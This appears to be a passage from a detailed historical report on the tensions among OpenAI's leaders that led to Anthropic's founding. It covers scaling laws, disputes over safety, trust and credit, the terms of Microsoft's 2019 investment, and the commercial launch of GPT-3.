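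The improvement may look sudden partly because an answer with one wrong digit earned no points, so a model could have been getting gradually closer to the right answers before its score rose. On other tasks, the models still did poorly. None of the eight could reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 was only beginning to do better than chance on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another.

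Kaplan and colleagues had expected something like this. They compared loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth without showing which inventions are behind it. This is uncomfortable for anyone worried about safety, because developers can be fairly confident that the next model will be better but can't tell from the curve which new abilities it will have.

The formulas do not cover safety either. A model lowers its loss by predicting human writing accurately, whether that writing is kind, false or abusive. The studies contain a few relevant measurements, with mixed results. Brown and colleagues asked people to tell short news articles written by models from real ones. People's accuracy fell from 76% for the smallest model to 52% for GPT-3, barely better than chance, so the potential for misuse grew with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla predicted text better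 than Gopher but produced about as much toxic language. It was considerably more truthful on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

All of these tests concern the behaviour of existing models, not the founders' main worry, which was that a much more capable system would escape human control. The scaling research gave them a reason to think a system that capable might arrive sooner, but it did not show that the system would be dangerous or that anyone could make it safe.

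### From prediction to urgency

Judging from the papers, Amodei's interviews and journalists' reports, the founders seem to have reasoned roughly as follows. AI improves predictably as developers use more compute, and anyone with enough money can buy compute. Very powerful systems may therefore arrive within years, and the best-funded laboratories will build them. If so, the character and judgement of the people running those laboratories are themselves a safety problem.

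The claim about predictable improvement has good support if "improvement" means lower loss. GPT-3 is also fair evidence that lower loss brings broader abilities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where participants found it remarkable that such abilities came "merely from scaling". Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

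The prediction that the trend would continue all the way to AGI was a judgement, since no measurement of loss marks the point at which a system becomes AGI, and the formulas were bound to break down somewhere. Amodei was less certain than the memo's title might suggest. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought of it as "a 50/50 thing", though much more likely than other people believed. But for people influenced by effective altruism, a 50% chance of such a dangerous technology would be ample reason to start preparing.

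There is some evidence that Amodei's team took the possibility seriously at the time. According to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, his safety team feared before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach AGI. The profile's reporters found that this concern held up Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months. If the report is right, the team was sincere but badly wrong about GPT-3, which answered only about a quarter of four-digit sums correctly. The team could predict from the curves that the model would be better than GPT-2, but not how far it would still be from AGI.

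The evidence partly supports the claim that money decides who wins. Each equal step down in loss requires multiplying the compute, so costs rise very steeply and few organisations can pay for the later steps. One participant in the workshop compared training models like GPT-3 to running large particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills. In his 2021 founding plan for Anthropic, Amodei predicted that building AGI would cost only about $10 billion, according to 龙's account of Roose's article. This was ten times what OpenAI's first donors had pledged, but a large technology company could easily afford it.

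A sceptic could instead use the same curves to argue that, if halving the loss takes a million times the compute, progress might become unaffordable long before AGI. Chinchilla also counts against a strict reading of the memo, because Hoffmann and colleagues found a better training recipe and beat a model four times as large without using more compute. Money clearly mattered, but so did research skill. A small group with good ideas might be able to compete with a richer one, which would have encouraged people thinking of starting a company.

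Amodei and his colleagues judged Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's fitness to lead OpenAI by how they thought the two had behaved, not by anything in the scaling papers. But the research made that judgement seem more urgent. Amodei believed that OpenAI's chief executive might soon control the most powerful technology ever built, which Z Finance describes as a long-standing fear of his. Distrust of the chief executive was therefore more serious than it would have been at an ordinary software company.

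The people who stayed at OpenAI had seen the same scaling curves. Sutskever had argued for scaling early, and OpenAI's leaders had created the capped-profit company to pay for compute. They could accept every step of the argument except the last and conclude that OpenAI should raise money quickly, including by selling access to GPT-3. So belief in scaling alone does not explain why some people left and others stayed.

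The scaling-law research helps explain why the researchers who left started a company. If the most important systems would be the largest ones, researchers at a university or think tank could study the dangers of large models, but without the money to train such models they would have little influence over how others built them. According to 龙, Amodei considered giving up in 2019 and moving to DeepMind. Kaplan suggested that they take the safety-minded people with them and start their own company.

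## How did relations among OpenAI's leaders break down?

Greg Brockman and the Amodeis knew each other socially before they worked together at OpenAI. In 2016 Dario and Daniela Amodei shared a house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with Daniela's fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman, who had met Daniela at Stripe, often visited. He had tried and failed to hire Dario for OpenAI's founding team in 2015. Most public information about their later quarrels comes from Hagey's article, which To Vima republished.

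### The argument on Delano Avenue

One day in early 2016, Brockman, Dario and Karnofsky debated the right way to build AI. Brockman argued that if the technology was going to change everyone's life as much as they all expected, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to share the boldest forecasts with the public. Dario said it would be better to tell the government first about sensitive subjects such as the speed of progress.

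Brockman concluded that the other two did not want the public to know what was happening at the frontier of AI. This is a stronger position than Hagey attributes to Dario, who was talking about particular claims and whom to tell first. Years later, Brockman came to see the exchange as an example of a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Dario had by then become one of the people most outspoken in public about AI's effects on society.

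The argument probably did little damage at the time. Dario joined OpenAI a few months later, and he and Brockman stayed up late together training AI agents to solve video games. The argument can easily look like an early sign of the split now that they run rival companies.

Dario remained more cautious than his colleagues about sharing information. From 2018 he pressed OpenAI to check papers for "information hazards" before publication, according to Z Finance. An information hazard is a fact that could do harm by becoming known, such as news of a breakthrough that reaches a hostile government. He also worried that other countries would hack into OpenAI and steal its research.

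### Layoffs and the Countries plan

The first serious rift came in 2017. Universe, a project to train AI agents to play games and use computers as people do, was going badly. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main donor, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of OpenAI's 60 employees then lost their jobs, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Dario watched his colleagues go one by one and thought the process was needlessly cruel.

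Hagey does not report how Brockman and Sutskever saw the layoffs. They could have pointed out that the request came from Musk, whose money the lab depended on. But Altman and Dario agreed early in 2018 that employees had lost faith in the two men's leadership, which suggests that much of the staff blamed them.

The Countries plan, the idea of raising money from governments, grew out of a proposal for preventing an arms race. In the autumn of 2017 Dario hired an ethics and policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested in a presentation to OpenAI's leaders that OpenAI could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually help bring about an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money. When Dario asked which governments he had in mind, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order.

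According to 龙, Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it away from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell early and spend the money on research.

Jack Clark described a more aggressive logic to Farrow and Marantz, whose New Yorker article the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Clark said Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's self-interested choice leaves all of them worse off. Every government would feel it had to pay, because refusing while its rivals were paying would be dangerous.

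Hedley was aghast. He told Farrow and Marantz that the executives did not dispute the premise, which he summed up as taking what might be the most destructive technology ever invented and asking, "what if we sold it to Putin?" Dario thought that selling AGI to Russia and China amounted to treason, and he considered resigning. In his December 2017 email he warned of human-rights atrocities and an arms race, and wrote that the plan would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. More basically, according to 量子位, he questioned how OpenAI could still claim to be working for all of humanity if it sold access to AGI.

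OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman has said he was not serious, according to thezvi, who thinks the reporting suggests otherwise. Farrow and Marantz cite several people involved and documents from the time, and they found that executives had discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. Talking to a donor goes further than most brainstorming ideas get, but it is far short of making an offer to a government.

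The two sides may disagree partly over wording. In 量子位's account, OpenAI's leaders started with the idea of an international consortium whose members would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks. They later considered having countries compete to pay for priority access. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also describes a plan for access to AGI. A company can sell early access to a system without handing over the system, so OpenAI's denial could be literally true and most of Dario's objection could still hold.

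There are also two accounts of how the plan ended. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. But according to 龙, OpenAI shelved the plan because Microsoft invested, which did not happen until 2019. The first explanation fits better with Hagey's finding that the idea circulated only briefly. OpenAI's leaders may have dropped the plan because employees might quit, then had no need to revive it once Microsoft invested.

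In 2018 Dario tried to turn his objection into a rule, proposing that any company or government wanting access to AGI from OpenAI's for-profit arm would have to respect democratic norms and human rights, according to Z Finance. Other managers replied that OpenAI was not capable of judging whether a government or company met that standard, and the proposal failed. Their concern was practical and does not show that they were indifferent to human rights.

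### Altman's two promises

After Musk left in early 2018, Altman took over leadership. He needed to keep Dario, who was willing to stay as long as Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge. Altman promised that they would not be.

Soon afterwards, at a meeting about who would report to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had also given him and Sutskever the power to dismiss Altman if they became unhappy with his performance. Dario felt that this conflicted with what Altman had promised him.

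Farrow and Marantz describe the arrangement as a secret handshake deal in which Altman would become chief executive but resign if the other two thought it necessary. Altman disputes that description and says he took the job only because he was asked to, but all three men confirmed that the pact existed. Brockman called it informal and said that Altman had volunteered it over their objections. Thezvi quotes Brockman as calling the gesture "purely altruistic". The board was alarmed to learn that its chief executive had in effect appointed a second board.

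The two promises do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can have the power to dismiss a chief executive without running the company. But Dario had asked for his because he doubted Brockman and Sutskever's leadership, and a chief executive who has agreed to resign if two colleagues ask has a strong reason to keep them happy. Altman may have thought he was reassuring everyone, but if so, he did it by telling each side only the part it wanted to hear.

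The pact is now beyond dispute, but the promise to Dario is less certain because Hagey does not name a source for it or give Altman's version. Over the next two years, according to 龙, Dario began keeping a record of times he believed Altman had misled him.

### Keeping Brockman off the language models

Brockman wanted to join the work on language models that Alec Radford had begun. Dario, the research director, did not want Brockman involved at all. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario on his behalf.

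Daniela, who was leading the project with Radford, also told Brockman he couldn't work on it. When Altman asked her whether there was any way to include Brockman, she offered to stop leading it rather than accept him. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way.

The quarrel then spread to the staff. At a meeting, Dario listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified and felt that senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

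Brockman had good reason to feel hurt. He was a co-founder and a prolific programmer, and Dario had publicly argued for shutting him out of the laboratory's most promising research. But a research director is supposed to decide who works on what, and forcing an unwanted colleague on Radford would have been risky. Radford did not follow the Amodeis to Anthropic, so even if Dario described Radford's feelings accurately, they did not make Radford his ally.

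The outcome also shows how much power Dario had, since he and his sister overruled one of OpenAI's founders even though Altman had sided with the founder. According to Z Finance, a former colleague told The Information that Dario sometimes went to the office library and watched YouTube videos to calm down. He often clashed with Altman and Brockman over who should run important projects. Daniela usually acted as a buffer, helped by her years with Brockman at Stripe, but she took part in this dispute.

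### Credit and a promotion

Dario also felt that he did not get enough recognition. He told people that Altman played down his role. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast, since Brockman had contributed less to it than Dario had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. Dario asked who the slides were for, and was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman had not told him they were about to meet former President Barack Obama.

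This may have been about more than vanity, because someone who briefs a former president can influence how politicians think about AI, and Dario had believed since at least 2016 that such conversations needed care.

His confidence in Altman fell further in mid-2019, when he discovered that the terms of Microsoft's investment would let Microsoft block a merger between OpenAI and another laboratory. According to 量子位, he wrote to colleagues that year that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary because commercial pressure could override it. Yet he also asked for a promotion to vice president of research.

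Altman agreed. In November 2019 he emailed the board that Dario would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In the email, which Hagey quotes, Altman also wrote that Dario had agreed, as a condition, "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when other people wanted to pursue them.

The email is Altman's summary of a private agreement, and Dario might have worded it differently, but it is better evidence than anyone's memory. Altman probably would not have mentioned publicity to the board unless credit was already an issue between them, so OpenAI's supporters did not invent that motive after Anthropic became a competitor. The condition also suggests that by 2019 Altman saw Dario's criticism of other people's work as a problem.

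Dario's request for a bigger job is harder to interpret. It suggests he had not completely given up on OpenAI. A larger role would have given him more recognition and more power to restrain the people he distrusted, so he could have asked for it out of ambition, concern about safety, or both.

### Complaints about the Amodeis' circle

Dario's group at OpenAI became known as "the pandas". He had worn a panda outfit to Daniela and Karnofsky's costume-themed wedding. Some colleagues were less affectionate. According to Z Finance, one former executive told The Information that the safety team felt like a priesthood.

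One complaint was about secrecy. OpenAI's employees were used to sharing their work in Slack channels and a code repository open to the whole company. Two people told The Information that Dario's safety team made many of its channels and repositories private, and that his later team, which developed GPT-3 and other models, did the same. He often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies.

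The private channels kept information from other people at OpenAI. Dario could cite the Charter in his defence, since OpenAI had warned in it that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, but the Charter was about publishing to the outside world. Dario was accusing Altman of hiding things from him at the time, and colleagues could reasonably make the same complaint about Dario's own teams.

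Another complaint was that Dario used safety to end arguments. A former colleague quoted by 龙 recalled that he would declare that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right. People outside the safety teams found this infuriating. Anyone who disagreed risked sounding as if they did not care about the dangers of AI. The group also used safety jargon that non-technical staff could not follow.

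Some managers suspected that Dario was using safety to gain control over decisions, 量子位 reports. Seven people who had worked with him told The Information that he had continually sought more control over the technology he and his colleagues were building. Dario believed that managers would overrule any safety measure that conflicted with commercial interests. One person who had spoken with him told Roose that OpenAI had a new crisis every day, and that Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours unless Dario threw a fit.

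Both sides could be right. A head of safety who can't stop anything can only give advice, so it is not surprising that Dario wanted more control, and this doesn't prove that his concern was insincere. His colleagues' complaint about how he argued could be valid whatever his motives were, because if saying "safety" ends a discussion, nobody gets to ask whether the proposed measure would make anything safer.

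### The accusation of plotting

The truce that followed Dario's promotion lasted a few months. Altman then summoned Dario and Daniela to a conference room and accused them of plotting against him and urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard about it from another senior executive, so Daniela called in that executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. According to Hagey, Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

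Farrow and Marantz tell much the same story, drawing partly on Dario's notes. According to the notes, Altman claimed to have it on "good authority" that the siblings were plotting a coup. A person briefed on the exchange told the reporters that Altman said, "I didn't even say that", and that Daniela replied, "You just said that." In their account, as quoted by thezvi, Altman told them that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

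The different descriptions could all refer to the same conduct. Encouraging employees to tell the board about sincere concerns is reasonable. Organising the complaints is office politics, and Altman might well call it a coup if the aim is to remove him as chief executive.

Altman had some reason to be nervous about the board, because Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was on it. Karnofsky had objected to the capped-profit structure because he thought it seriously undervalued the nonprofit. Farrow and Marantz cite notes from the time that record him voting against it, but OpenAI's minutes record an abstention, and the company says that several employees remember it that way. The New York Times reported in 2023, citing three unnamed people, that Dario and other researchers did at some point ask the board to push Altman out.

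Even if Altman's suspicion was justified, he may not have been honest about where it came from. He may have invented or exaggerated what the executive had told him, or she may have said something in private that she was unwilling to repeat in front of the Amodeis. His alleged denial of a claim he had just made would be harder to excuse. But the published accounts of that moment may all come from the siblings or people they talked to, and Altman disputes at least part of the story.

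### The peer reviews of March 2020

By March 2020, relations among the executives were so tense that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one about Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He showed it first to Altman, who called it "tough but fair".

Daniela had clashed with Brockman and Mira Murati several times over safety, according to 量子位. To think through conflicts at work, she and Karnofsky gave their stuffed animals personalities and half-jokingly used them to role-play management problems. A lazy cat called Jinji urged her to cancel meetings, and a pink bear called Maura was a demanding manager with an eye for detail.

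Daniela wrote Brockman a long, point-by-point rebuttal of his review, and the argument became so intense that he offered to withdraw the review. Hagey does not say which processes he objected to. Since Daniela was responsible for safety and policy, some of them may have been safety checks that she thought OpenAI needed and he saw as red tape.

Altman's approval of the review probably made things worse. He may have meant only that Brockman's criticism was reasonable feedback, but Daniela had recently shouted at him in a conference room and had little reason to expect him to judge the matter impartially.

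### Principle, trust and authority

Some of the episodes were disputes of principle about what OpenAI should do with its technology. Others were about whether colleagues could believe each other, or about who had authority and received credit. The quality of the evidence also varies considerably from episode to episode.

| Episode | Main kind of dispute | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell about AI progress, 2016 | Principle | Recollections from years later |
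| Layoffs, 2017 | Principle and trust | Recollections from years later |
| Countries plan, 2017 | Principle | Dario's December 2017 email; other documents from the time |
| Altman's promises, 2018 | Trust and authority | All three men confirm the pact, but not the promise to Dario |
| Brockman and the language models | Principle, trust and authority | Recollections from years later |
| Obama meeting, 2018 | Credit | Recollections from years later |
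| Promotion, 2019 | Authority and credit | Altman's November 2019 email |
| Accusation of plotting, about early 2020 | Trust | Dario's notes; Altman's partial acknowledgement |
| Peer reviews, 2020 | Authority and trust | Recollections from years later |

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarizes Hagey's article and finds plenty of evidence in it for the official explanation, that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. It also points to personal slights, power struggles and a feeling of being overlooked, particularly between Brockman and Dario.

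The fight over the language models is the clearest example of how these motives mixed. Dario believed that such systems might lead to AGI, and Brockman had recently proposed raising money for AGI from rival governments, so Dario cared on principle who built them. He already distrusted Brockman's leadership after the layoffs. He was also defending his authority as research director over a project that would make the reputation of whoever led it. Any one of these reasons would have been enough for him to keep Brockman out, and he may not have known himself which mattered most.

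## What did the 2019 Microsoft investment change, and why was it disputed?

While OpenAI's leaders were quarrelling over who should work on language models, they were seeking funding for the work. On 22 July 2019 they announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion. The money and the computers that came with it made GPT-3 possible, but the negotiations gave Dario Amodei one of his main reasons for distrusting Sam Altman.

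### What the companies announced

Greg Brockman wrote in a blog post that Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would therefore do its computing on Azure, Microsoft's service for renting computing power. The two companies would also build new supercomputers together. OpenAI intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

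In its own press release, Microsoft (2019) called itself the preferred partner for "new AI technologies", without the words "pre-AGI". The pre-AGI limit mattered to OpenAI because it meant Microsoft was not buying the system OpenAI ultimately hoped to build. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) explains that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access if it decided that the AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about that in 2019.

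Brockman told Fortune that the deal did not contradict OpenAI's founding philosophy. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would use the income to pay for its work on AGI.

The announcements left out several terms that later became public. Some appear in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on whether the partnership amounted to a merger. Others come from court exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit, examined by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Musk's lawyers chose those exhibits to support his case, so they are only part of the record.

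| Subject | Announced in July 2019 | Disclosed later |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1 billion | An option for Microsoft to invest a second $1 billion |
| Selling the technology | Microsoft is the "preferred partner" | Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership |
| OpenAI's board | Nothing | Microsoft could appoint a director to the nonprofit, but never did |
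| Mergers and changes of structure | Nothing | Microsoft's approval required in practice |

The term in the second row is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI itself began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Either the term was narrower than the CMA's one-sentence description, or Microsoft agreed to an exception. Microsoft's right to appoint a director is also surprising, since the nonprofit's board was supposed to put the mission ahead of investors. But one director could not have outvoted the others, and Microsoft gave up the right in 2023.

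### Why OpenAI needed a rich partner

OpenAI justified the deal by saying that it was producing increasingly powerful technologies, each of which needed a lot of capital for computing. "The most obvious way to cover costs is to build a product," Brockman wrote in OpenAI's announcement, but he thought that this would change the company's focus. To avoid that, OpenAI would license its technology to Microsoft, which would turn it into products while OpenAI's researchers carried on with research.

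By then OpenAI had largely exhausted its cheaper sources of computing. GeekWire found that in 2016 OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for a $10 million commitment. That year Altman negotiated a replacement deal with Microsoft, which he described to Musk as a $50 million donation of computing over three years. Cloud companies could justify such discounts as advertising while the amounts were small. But in 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, and a Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google. By early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had complained that OpenAI treated his company like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train neural networks.

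Scott had changed his mind by June 2019. He wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and to Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of backing OpenAI. Nadella later testified that he and Scott decided to invest because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives.

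Amodei directed research that had helped persuade OpenAI it needed far more computing power and had given Microsoft a reason to supply it. He could hardly have objected to a large investor as such unless he was willing to give up that research.

The cap on investors' returns was supposed to stop an investor from pushing OpenAI to put profit first. Eight days before the announcement, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, so it was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make money mainly from Azure if OpenAI succeeded, and the cap did not limit that income. An investor that also sells OpenAI its computing earns more whenever OpenAI trains a bigger model or serves more customers, regardless of the payouts on its shares.

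### Did fears about GPT-3 hold up the deal?

A single former OpenAI executive, cited in The Information's 2026 profile of Amodei (translated by Z Finance), claimed that Amodei's safety team delayed the investment for months because it feared GPT-3 might amount to AGI. Colleagues who wanted OpenAI's young commercial business to get moving were annoyed.

The safety concern may have held up the contract because Microsoft was to have access only to technology short of AGI. If OpenAI's next model might be AGI, the two companies needed to know what Microsoft was paying for. This is a guess, as the executive apparently did not explain how the concern was connected to the contract.

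The executive may have overstated how long Amodei's team delayed the deal. The same executive compared the safety team to a priesthood, so was no admirer of it. OpenAI did not announce the capped-profit company, which made the investment possible, until March 2019. Scott was still arguing for the investment in June, and Hood was commenting on the terms in mid-July. Microsoft's own hesitation could therefore explain at least some of the months that the executive blamed on Amodei's team.

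If the story is broadly right, Amodei had considerable influence over the deal. He used it to ask for conditions.

### The merger veto

Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the Charter's merge-and-assist clause, which promised that OpenAI would help a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first. Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the Microsoft deal was closing, Amodei discovered that someone had added a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in a passage quoted by thezvi.

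An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, found by GeekWire, supports the central claim. It concerns Microsoft's right to approve "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. The partnership agreement required approval by a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors), with each partner's vote weighted by its contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so the other limited partners could not approve a merger without its approval, even if they all agreed.

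This mattered so much to Amodei because Microsoft's consent would now be required for a merger OpenAI had already promised to make. In March 2019, OpenAI had said that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received little or nothing. If Google's DeepMind had come close to AGI in the early 2020s, and OpenAI's board had judged it careful enough to deserve help, OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft to approve handing its investment to Google. Microsoft was investing in OpenAI largely because it feared falling behind Google, so it would have had the strongest reason to refuse in exactly the situation the promise was meant for.

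The promise kept some value despite the veto, because OpenAI could still have helped another laboratory without merging. According to the CMA, OpenAI remained free to decide which models to develop and what research to pursue. But such help would have been awkward, because the staff would still have held shares in OpenAI, most of OpenAI's computers would still have belonged to Microsoft, and Microsoft would still have held its licence. A merger was the simplest way to end the race, and 龙, summarising Roose's article in The Atlantic, calls an acquisition the most likely way of carrying out the promise.

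Investors commonly ask for a say over mergers. Somebody who puts $1 billion into a company doesn't want its managers to give it away the following year, and Microsoft had no board seat it could use to prevent that. Even a chief executive who cared about the Charter might have accepted the term to get the money. Amodei's "eighty per cent" reflects how much a single clause mattered to him, and other people at OpenAI could reasonably have given it less weight.

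### What Altman is said to have told Amodei

The argument over the veto soon became an argument about Altman's honesty, and here the two main accounts differ.

In the New Yorker, Farrow and Marantz write that Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud, pointed to the text, and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman directly that it was there. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this.

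Roose gives a different account in The Atlantic, in which Amodei wanted the contract to guarantee that Microsoft could not veto an acquisition of OpenAI. According to 龙, Altman told him that Microsoft would not accept this. Amodei was convinced that Altman had either given way to close the deal quickly or never raised the point, and had then lied about it. 量子位, summarising the same article, adds that Altman first promised to deal with the request, then failed to get it into the contract and let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman said he did not recall the dispute.

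The accusation against Altman differs between the two versions. In the New Yorker's account, he made a false statement about a document in front of him. In The Atlantic's, he may have made a false statement about a private negotiation, which Amodei could not check. It would also be strange for Altman to do both, because if he had just explained that Microsoft rejected a limit on its veto, he knew the veto existed and would be foolish to deny it.

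Both stories could be true if Altman first denied that there was a veto and then, after Amodei showed him the text, said that Microsoft had insisted on it. He might have agreed to Amodei's demand earlier, then failed to persuade Microsoft or never raised it with them. Perhaps he denied the veto because he had not read the latest draft closely. This sequence fits everything the reporters describe, but none of their accounts sets it out in full.

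Altman's denial could also have a more innocent explanation. The court exhibits suggest that the agreement gave approval rights to "a majority of limited partners". If so, Microsoft's power came from its 85% share and not necessarily from any sentence naming it. Altman could have meant that the contract contained no special veto for Microsoft, which would have been narrowly correct but quite misleading. Farrow and Marantz describe Amodei pointing to the text, which counts somewhat against this reading.

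Altman's failure to remember neither confirms nor refutes the story. Someone negotiating the largest deal of his career could plausibly forget one argument about it seven years later, though this is a little less plausible if a colleague really had to be called in to settle what the contract said. That colleague could be an independent witness, but thezvi's excerpt does not name them.

The evidence is mixed on whether Microsoft would have refused Amodei's term. OpenAI was in a weak position in June 2019. Musk had left, Microsoft had turned down OpenAI's last big request, and Gates opposed the investment. Altman had good reason not to risk the deal over a situation that might never arise. But Scott was alarmed about Google, and Nadella wanted to go ahead. Holmes and colleagues found that Microsoft had also been relaxed about losing access to AGI. In 2018 its head of AI research had written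 that he could see no immediate breakthrough towards AGI at OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Executives who thought AGI was remote might have accepted a narrow exception allowing a merger when another project was close to building it. However, this would have been a bigger concession than the AGI provision, because they could lose the whole company in a merger and not just its final product.

Amodei suspected that Altman had conceded too easily, and Altman's later emails make this somewhat more plausible. In February 2021, while negotiating Microsoft's next investment, Altman told its executives that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". But he wrote this after Amodei had left and about a different deal, so it does not establish what he said to Microsoft in 2019.

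### Did the deal cause the split?

In May 2021, Waters and Kruppa wrote in the Financial Times that the schism followed "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment. They did not say whether the investment caused those differences, but many later writers took the report to mean that Amodei left because OpenAI had accepted Microsoft's money.

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was false that his group had left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, though there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do it. He had an interest in denying that the deal was the reason. Anthropic had by then taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so he could not easily argue that accepting money from a cloud company was a reason to resign.

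But his behaviour at the time supports his account. He would have had little use for a ranked list of conditions if he had wanted to stop the investment. He stayed for 17 months after the announcement, asked for a promotion during that time, and led the team that trained GPT-3 on chips Microsoft provided. When he thought about leaving in 2019, he considered DeepMind, which Google owned outright. A technology company's minority stake in OpenAI would have been an odd reason to move there.

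Amodei's objections to the terms of the deal do not show that he objected to the deal itself. He may have stayed so long despite being disappointed, as people often do, because he did not want to abandon GPT-3 halfway.

Amodei could consistently believe that OpenAI needed Microsoft, that the merger veto conceded too much, and that Altman had misled him about it. The belief that he had been misled would have done the most lasting damage. If Altman had told him in May that Microsoft insisted on the veto, Amodei would still have lost his most important demand, but he could have argued for a narrower version, gone to the board or resigned before the deal closed. As he tells it, Altman made him a promise, and he then found out from the contract that Altman had not kept it. After that, he would have trusted Altman's assurances about safety less, including those that had nothing to do with Microsoft.

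Still, the quarrel about honesty was partly connected to the money. OpenAI would not have been negotiating over its Charter if it had not needed $1 billion, and the investment gave its leaders a new reason to find paying customers. Amodei had warned colleagues in 2019 that commercial pressure could override OpenAI's progress on safety. By 2022, GeekWire reports, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue. Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her reaching the target was important to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. Amodei had left more than a year earlier, so the target cannot have been among his reasons for leaving, but he had predicted well where the pressure would come from.

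He was also right that Microsoft had gained real influence. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence its policy, but Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to do so since 2019. The approval rights over "Major Decisions" that alarmed Amodei also mattered in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. A Microsoft executive testified that the rights covered this change, which Amodei had probably not had in mind.

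## How did the commercial release of GPT-3 widen the dispute?

In July 2019 Greg Brockman wrote that building a product would change OpenAI's focus. Less than eleven months later OpenAI launched one, an API that let businesses use GPT-3. Amodei had been worrying about commercial pressure in general, and now he and his colleagues had to settle who should get access to a particular model and who would decide.

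### From withholding GPT-2 to renting out GPT-3

OpenAI had been much more hesitant with GPT-2. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters, because it feared people would use the full one to produce disinformation. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then, two recent master's graduates had recreated the software, according to Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020). OpenAI said that awareness of the risks had grown and that it had seen no evidence of misuse.

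The graduates' copy showed that withholding a model delays its spread only briefly if outsiders can afford to build their own. GPT-3 cost far more to train, so OpenAI could expect to control access to it for longer.

OpenAI launched the API on 11 June 2020, about two weeks after describing GPT-3 in a paper. Customers sent in text and got back a continuation, but OpenAI ran the model on its own system and never gave them the parameters. The first users included Reddit, the search company Algolia and the study-aid company Quizlet, and VentureBeat also listed the chatbot maker Replika and the legal research firm Casetext. OpenAI began with a private beta, open only to users it had approved, which was free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

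OpenAI (2020) defended the product mainly by arguing that it needed revenue to pay for research, safety and policy work, and that offering access it could later withdraw "feels inherently safer" than publishing the model permanently, because nobody could predict all its uses. It promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

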